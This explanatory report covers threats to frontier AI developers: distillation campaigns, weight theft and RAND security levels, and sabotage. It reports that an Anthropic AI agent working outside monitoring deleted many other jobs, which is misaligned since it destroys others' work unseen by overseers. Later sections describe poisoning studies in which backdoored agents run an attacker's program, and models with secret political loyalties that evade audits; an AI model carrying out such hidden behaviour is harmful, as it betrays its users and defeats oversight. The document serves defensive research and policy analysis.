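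The best evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company comes from NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. They show that the agency got into Huawei's networks, according to Nextgov/FCW. Huawei was then best known for telephone equipment and now also designs China's leading AI chips. American officials have long said that they spy for national security and do not pass secrets to American companies. China denies all involvement in overseas cyber espionage, according to an April 2025 news report from Fidelity, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. That denial is hard to believe after Xu's conviction and two decades of intrusions that several governments and many companies have attributed to China.

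### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, in March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers. The leak violated Meta's terms but did not require breaking into its servers.

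The finding still appears to hold a year later. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reviewers' warnings of what could happen if someone stole the companies' best models, but there was no report that anyone had.

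The nearest thing to a theft in 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company offered only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group got access to it through a contractor in April, on the day Anthropic launched the programme. One member of the group did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group guessed where the model was online using information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. The intruders could query the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out.

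### How distillation works

Distillation gives a developer some of another model's abilities without its weights. A language model writes by giving every possible next fragment of text (a token) a probability and then picking one. In the textbook form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". If the teacher gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it *q*(*x*), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

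−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The result is smallest when the two models agree. Say the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% scores 0.74. If it matched the teacher exactly, it would score 0.38.

Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, not the probabilities. But each answer is a random draw from those probabilities, so a student model trained on enough answers is pushed towards the same result, though it needs more answers than it would if it could see the probabilities.

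Answers that show the steps of a solution are more useful than results alone, because the student model can learn the method. The teacher model can also grade the student's work. For example, if the student writes eight solutions to a programming problem, the teacher grades them, and training makes the student more likely to write solutions like those with high grades. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, says DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude in this way.

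Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor that forbids it.

### What the companies and the US government allege

In February 2026, three American developers alleged that others had tried to collect their models' answers. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to do this automatically and had disguised where the requests came from. Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

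That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so no single account had to look unusual. The accounts came from commercial proxy services, which resell access to customers the developer would turn away. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic, according to Just Security. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

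On September 8 the US government itself accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the agency responsible for the cyber security of American infrastructure). The table combines the advisory's claims with the numbers of exchanges that The Next Web reported from Anthropic's disclosure.

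| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, February) | What the agencies allege (September) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Copied reasoning and programming skills for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Not named | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
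| StepFun | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the six, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. All of these claims remain official allegations. The developers can see their own traffic, so they are well placed to know that the accounts existed, but they have a harder time establishing who was behind a proxy or what that customer did with the answers.

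### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The agencies claim, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' work but "the critical core of it". Although scale indicates how much the companies took, it doesn't establish how much worse their models would be without distillation.

The amounts are small by the standards of AI training. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be about 0.002% of that. These models must learn most of what they know from other sources.

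Small amounts of data can still matter a great deal in the refinement stage of training, which Bengio and colleagues credit with a growing share of recent progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had generated itself made them much better at mathematics. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times as many, although some were probably ordinary work, since the agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude to write its own software. Distillation could therefore supply little of a company's training data and still account for a fair amount of its model's skill.

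DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. During peer review of its paper on R1, which the journal Nature published in September 2025, the developers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be certain that the denial was true. But other groups had since got strong results with similar methods, which suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's answers. The denial does not cover Claude, DeepSeek's later models or the other five companies.

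Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the alleged distillation period ended. The agencies may have meant updated versions of R1 and V3, which would explain most of the list. For Moonshot, they include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone build on. These problems look like careless drafting rather than invention, but they weaken the advisory because readers have to take most of its evidence on trust.

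The timing of Chinese progress fits more than one explanation. In June 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index at about a fifth of the running cost, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). GPT-5.5 is one of the models that the agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling, which suggests that distillation helped. But Chinese models were already about seven months behind on average before the alleged campaigns began, and the gap has stayed roughly the same. Distillation may have changed little, or it may have made up for the growing shortage of chips and kept the gap from widening. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. It also cites an observation from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers stay so close.

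"Partly" seems about right. Even Just Security, which calls for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they have not released. He was not discussing distillation and gave no evidence, but if he is right, the developers probably depend less on copying than the agencies think. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the accused companies could do.

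### Is breaking a contract a cyber attack?

To distil a rival's model, a company sends questions to a service open to paying customers and collects the answers. This is improper because the developer's terms forbid it and the company hides its identity to get an account.

Anthropic calls the campaigns "attacks", with some justification. The companies allegedly used thousands of false identities, got around a ban on customers in China and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked them. Intelligence services use much the same methods. The agencies also say that MiniMax gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructions meant to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. That is closer to tampering, but it would have affected only MiniMax's own sessions.

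American law is unclear on this. Just Security notes that no court has decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets when the developer sells them to the public. A charge of unauthorised access to a computer might fit better because of the false accounts. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with valid access do not break that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would have to argue that an account opened under a false name never gave valid access.

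American developers are also in an awkward position to complain, because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it and sometimes in breach of a website's terms. The cases differ, because a novelist does not sell a service that competes with the model, and most websites do not check who their readers are. But anyone who considers breaking terms of use a cyber attack would have to apply that rule to both.

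The alleged conduct is closer to fraud and breach of contract than to a cyber attack. The label matters because governments claim a right to retaliate for cyber attacks but not for commercial disputes.

### Thefts that never become public

Some victims do not disclose thefts publicly. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. The company told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it more than a year later, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but nobody outside the company could check this.

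Other victims never find out. Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and was still working at Google in December 2023, even though the judge thought his methods feeble. A professional would presumably have been harder to catch. The cases that reach court are therefore likely to involve clumsier methods and people who live in the victim's country, where the police can arrest them.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened, for the same reason. If one in ten such thefts becomes public within a few years, the chance that five would all have stayed secret is 59% (0.9^5), while for thirty it is only 4%. On that assumption, dozens of thefts are unlikely, but a handful could easily have been missed. A thief who offered a stolen model to the public would risk recognition, because its answers would closely resemble the original's, but an intelligence agency could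 use it privately for years.

The published cases are also a poor guide to which country steals more. In the United States, security companies publish their findings, newspapers investigate, and prosecutors have to show evidence in open court. Outsiders know about American operations in China mostly from Snowden's documents, which are more than a decade old, and from what Beijing chooses to announce.

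## How well can AI developers protect their models from a hostile state?

The leading American developers can probably keep most criminals away from their models' weights, but not a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. Anthropic has said this about its own security. Better protection is technically possible, but it would take years to build and would slow down research.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

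The usual measure of developers' security is a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal model weights. They included a method if they found a real case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

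| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing real credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 | A weakness hidden in a security product |
| Going around the security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data |
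| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Getting in through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, according to the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Upper limit of one operation |
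|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

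These budgets cover only the operation itself. A state has already paid for its hackers, tools and listening posts, so it can attempt operations that would be far too expensive for anyone starting from nothing. Still, even a state can afford few of the largest operations. The US Department of Defense, for example, budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020.

The experts then helped RAND score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score reflects the chance that one operation against an average technology company with SL1 security would get the attacker closer to the weights. States can try more than once, and RAND thinks the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred standard operations a year. If each operation had a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

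The scores determine what each level requires. If a route scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 3 for criminal syndicates, SL3 and every level above require a defence against it.

Eight of the 38 routes score 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states. Some routes depend on powers that only a government is likely to have. A criminal group might find or buy one unknown software flaw, but building a large stock takes years and a big staff. Soldiers can seize a data centre, and an intelligence agency may be able to tap the cables that connect it to others.

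The scores for states are the least certain. They are rough averages, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about governments. They disagreed most about how many unknown flaws states hold and about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a computer's radio emissions. RAND suspects that its assessments are, if anything, too low, because most advanced operations stay secret for years. It also assumed that the thief would be foreign. Developers would find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

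### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

The first two levels are mostly good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication. At SL3, a developer has to assume that the attacker may already have access, either as an employee or through an employee's login. The developer keeps the weights in a few closely watched places and reduces the number of people who can access them. Those people use software that makes the weights difficult to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

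SL4 adds isolation and hardware defences. Staff may not bring devices near the machines that store the weights, and special equipment limits how fast data can leave. An intruder who took over the developer's software could switch off a software limit, but not one built into separate hardware.

Limiting outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. Suppose the only link out of a secure room carries 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, but a thief who controlled the entire link would need about 230 days to send out a two-terabyte model. Serving the public takes far more capacity, and a thief who controlled 500 such links could send out the same model in about half a day.

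SL5 requires a developer to cut its most sensitive systems off from outside networks altogether. The developer also has to guard against chips being tampered with before they arrive, and against employees whom a foreign service has spent years cultivating. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against attackers of this kind.

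### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the reviews. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at the two developers, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

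Anthropic's objection is reasonable, though the company does not claim to be at SL4. Much of SL3 concerns things an outsider cannot see, such as how many people can access the weights and what the monitoring detects, so the reviewers could have rated the company too low or too high.

Anthropic has its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. That is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack as out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company and its critics therefore disagree mainly about whether it has reached SL3 or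 falls a little short.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten from the public version of its report. It disclosed that an AI agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources had deleted a large number of other jobs. The agent was outside the company's monitoring, and staff discovered it only because of the deletions, so a spy who deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed.

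In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) treats the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that it was part of a bug-hunting programme. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, so the discovery is partly evidence of good practice. Access to one of a company's systems is also only a first step towards reaching its model weights. Even so, an intelligence agency would be a much stronger opponent than three people with a commercial AI model.

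Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder, ai.rud.is reports, because new computing capacity comes from many providers, some with immature security, and attackers are improving faster than defences. The company also points out that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly will make stolen weights more attractive, since rivals will have fewer other ways to obtain the models' abilities.

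### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

RAND's original scale covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended it to the methods used to improve AI systems. The paper identified 44 routes of attack, again in nine categories, and proposed five levels of protection matched to the same five classes of attacker.

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than model weights. The weights are one enormous file, but an insight can be in many places at once, and a spy can pick some up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect insights, because a link that would take 230 days to transfer a two-terabyte model could send a page of notes in a fraction of a second. Many more people also need to know the methods than need to handle the weights.

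The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Suppose a developer has 200 researchers, each with a 1% chance of passing secrets to a foreign service in a given year. If everyone knows a particular method, there is an 87% chance that someone gives it away. If only 40 people know it, the chance is 33%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that compartments help a good deal and that even a fairly small group is hard to keep secure.

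Compartments also hinder research. A team with an unstable training run may never hear that another team has already solved the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security, while the top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. They don't say which insights should get this protection, so a developer would have to decide, and it might not know which of its experiments will matter until it sees the results.

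### Two plans for reaching SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft, and the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose advisers include security staff from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version, published in March 2026, focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

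In the proposed design, the whole research network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and its outgoing link is too slow to carry the weights away. Employees with the highest clearance work in pairs in the most sensitive areas and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

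According to the draft, private companies probably can't vet staff well enough without government help, and it is unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. Chipmakers also don't design current AI chips to resist an attacker with physical access, and new security features take years to develop.

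Developers make money by selling access to their models, so cutting a model off from the internet would lose them revenue. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which might earn more by using a model to improve its successors than by selling access to it. But OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so on the task force's timetable the protection could be ready only after the systems it is meant for.

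RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for data centres that run finished models at SL5 but do not train new ones. They would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says developers could build such centres today with proven technology, though it still recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. Because the centres would have fixed software, limited connections and little physical access, RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response rather than general use.

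Running a model is easier to secure than developing one, because researchers developing a model constantly change their code and want to inspect the weights. A secure centre for running models would not protect a model that a spy had already copied during training. It could still be valuable if a developer finished a model, found it unexpectedly dangerous, and needed somewhere safe to keep it.

### How much speed is security worth?

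In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's warning that isolated networks, stricter control of suppliers and tighter limits on staff access would all slow AI development. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay, but a rough calculation shows why it matters.

CAISI estimates that American developers lead China by eight months. If high security slowed them by 20% for a year, they would lose about 2.4 months of that lead, while a theft that let China catch up would lose them all eight. Considering the lead alone, the security would be worthwhile only if it prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a 30% chance of happening that year. If the slowdown were 5%, that threshold would be 7.5%.

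This leaves out the harm a stolen model could do, which might justify a much longer delay. It also treats the United States as a single developer. American companies compete with each other, and one that accepted a 20% slowdown alone could fall behind within months.

A developer could limit the slowdown in research by preparing for SL5 without switching it on. It could construct the buildings, order suitable chips and vet its staff while research continued at the usual pace. Both Nevo and the task force favour this approach. However, somebody must decide when to switch, and a company in a close race will always have a reason to wait. Switching to SL5 also wouldn't protect a model that had already been stolen.

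### Who should pay?

Nevo argues that the market will not provide enough security because companies bear only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose better protection costs a developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of a theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the protection saves it an expected $750 million and is a bad investment. If the theft would also do $45 billion of damage to everyone else, the total expected saving is $7.5 billion and the protection is worthwhile for society as a whole.

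The government could pay to close that gap. Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years, in which agencies would develop secure hardware and software, help screen staff, and test important AI systems every quarter with the methods a hostile state would use. The effort would end with government-owned SL5 data centres, run in partnership with companies at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified assessments of the threats they face.

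The alternative is to make companies pay, through regulation or liability. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If a company in the example above had to compensate everyone harmed by a theft, it would buy the protection without a subsidy. Anthropic (2026) accepts part of this principle, arguing in its June policy framework that following federal AI rules should not in itself protect a developer from liability under state law. In describing its scaling policy, however, Anthropic said that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and that its published security goals were not hard commitments. This is roughly what one would expect from Nevo's argument about competition.

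Holding AI developers liable for the theft of their models has practical problems when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The theft may never be discovered, and liability gives the company less reason to look for it or report it. A court would struggle to value a country's lost lead in AI, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Liability also can't give a private company access to classified intelligence or the legal powers needed for thorough vetting.

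The case for company liability is therefore strongest at SL3 and below, where developers can mostly buy or build what they need. RAND's report set out those measures in 2024, and the companies' owners profit from the models, so taxpayers have little reason to cover the cost. SL5 is different because only a government can provide some of what it requires, and much of SL4 probably falls in between. Public money could come with conditions, such as reaching SL3 first and reporting every serious intrusion.

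Government help could also make a rival more nervous. China might find it hard to distinguish between a government-owned data centre built to protect AI and the kind of government project to win the AI race that *The Manhattan Trap* warned could provoke an attack.

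## Could a rival disable or secretly alter an AI system?

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in small AI models using little poisoned data, and states have sabotaged other countries' scientific and industrial projects without the staff realising. No state is publicly known to have done either to a frontier model. How hard it would be depends on the aim, because delaying a project, making a system unreliable and giving it hidden behaviour require different kinds of access.

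### Three aims

| Aim | Most exposed stages | Access needed | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a project | Training, hardware, software supply | The developer's network, a supplier, or the data centre's power and cooling | Unusually frequent faults, or results that another system can't reproduce |
| Make a system unreliable | Data, training, deployment | Usually an insider or an intruder inside the network | Falling test scores, or a sudden jump in the model's errors |
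| Give it hidden behaviour | Data, refinement, deployment | The public web for early training data, usually an insider for later stages | Poisoned documents, or a suspicious action once the behaviour starts |

Small faults do not delay a project much. In 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. An intruder could probably add two more a day without attracting attention, but if each delayed the work by an hour, a 90-day training run would finish only about a week late. To set a rival back by months, a saboteur would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, ruin a whole run, or mislead researchers about which methods work.

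Damage to a finished model is fairly easy to detect, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering. Developers test their models constantly. They also save copies during training and record how many errors each copy makes, so crude changes to the weights would show up as a jump in errors. If an attacker instead replaces the whole file with an altered model, the developer can catch this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. However, a checksum can't reveal a flaw that was already in the file when the developer calculated the code.

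Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of hidden behaviour, because testers can find it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or state. A sophisticated version would need no trigger and could adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

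Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer trains on it, but they can't control whether it gets through the developer's filters. Data for the later refinement stage mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who could also study the filters first.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known example of covert cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. At the Natanz plant, thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactors and bombs. Their control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably got in on a removable drive.

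One attack sequence in Stuxnet raised the centrifuges' frequency from about 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 for 15 minutes, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* At that speed the rotors would probably fly apart. About 27 days later the code slowed the centrifuges for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the sequence began again. Meanwhile, the code showed the operators recordings of normal readings, according to Schneier on Security's *More Stuxnet News*. The plant's managers blamed human error, according to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*.

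Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Normal failures, at up to 10% a year, would account for about 220 in three months, so something unusual had probably happened. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts.

Estimates of the delay vary widely:

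- A German computer consultant put it at two years, according to Slashdot's *Stuxnet Virus Set Back Iran’s Nuclear Program by 2 Years*.
- The Washington institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion, Dawn reported. But it also found that the attack did not stop "or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, in a passage quoted by Iran Times' *Stuxnet hit ‘significant’*.
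- Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London found little verifiable evidence of crippling damage and called Stuxnet "of net benefit to Iran", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* She argued that it exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed, and that the number of centrifuges grew after its discovery, as Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports.

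The analysts disagree partly because they measured different things. Iran lost centrifuges and stopped expanding for a time, but its output of enriched uranium rose while this was happening. Nobody knows how much faster output would have risen without the attack. The two-year estimate came from an expert on the code, but it fits the inspectors' data poorly. A delay of some months to the plant's growth fits the data better.

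An older program is closer to what sabotage of AI research might look like. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes code from 2005 that slightly altered the results of engineering and physics simulations. It could spread through a facility's network, so a second computer would give the same wrong answer. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran. The Chinese security company Antiy calls it a "full-fledged military operation" in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. What damage it did, if any, is not publicly known.

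Similar code in an AI laboratory might make every promising training method look slightly worse than the old one, leading researchers to drop their best ideas. Repeating important experiments on a separate, uninfected system would expose the problem. But a large experiment is expensive to repeat, especially for a developer that is short of chips.

### How little data a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For DeepSeek's V3, 0.1% would be nearly nine million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

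Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Most of the larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

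The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This happened even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison was only 0.00016% of their training data.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would be of limited use to a hostile state. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survived realistic refinement. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

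Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The agents were supposed to run the attacker's program when a folder path containing a particular company's name appeared.

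The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request that contained the trigger. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of these requests, the mid-sized one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. On requests without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The agents also scored about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

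An agent that obeyed the trigger on only 8% of attempts could reach the 92.7% figure, so the attack may be less reliable than 92.7% sounds. The attack also took about 500,000 poisoned documents, not 250. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger phrase, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, which is still a problem if millions of people use the agent.

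Such small amounts of poisoned data are hard to find. In a data set the size of V3's, a random sample of a million documents would have about a 3% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. A developer could filter the whole set, but a filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag almost nine million of them.

Suspicious data can also appear harmless when tested by itself but alter a model when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael,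 and never in response to control questions. Apparently, the model learned that the name mattered from the contrast between the two sets of lists. The researchers used small models, but their finding suggests that developers who check each data set separately could miss this kind of tampering.

Removing a backdoor is even harder. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training data before use, partly because nobody knows an effective way to remove backdoors from a deployed model. Developers can instead limit what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This can stop a harmful action even if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor.

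### Are secret loyalties possible yet?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they call the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 conversations. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when doing so would help a particular politician. They did so in about 70% of the test conversations where they were meant to, and in under 3% of those where they were not.

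Auditors who could only question the models did not detect the loyalty with any of five standard techniques when they did not know which politician was involved. Even when they knew the politician, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. Reading the training data worked better. In one test, where an eighth of the data was poisoned, an AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations. Five of the seven it rated most worrying were poisoned.

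The loyalty was much harder to instil than a simple backdoor, which took fewer than 900 examples in the same study. Lamerton and Roger also controlled the last stage of training, which an outsider could not do. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoned web pages alone could create a sophisticated loyalty. They judged that models could not yet scheme for an attacker but might be able to in the near future. Developers have since released several stronger models, so that judgement may be out of date.

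None of these experiments shows that a state could make a frontier model plan and act on its behalf. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, and a trillion-weight model would be nearly eighty times as large. Greater size may not protect a model, though, because larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments, at least up to 4 billion weights. It is also unknown whether behaviour that adapts to each situation would be as easy to plant as a fixed command.

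### One model, many users

A state that wants to alter the software of a thousand organisations usually has to break into them one by one, but if they all use the same AI model, it needs to alter only that model.

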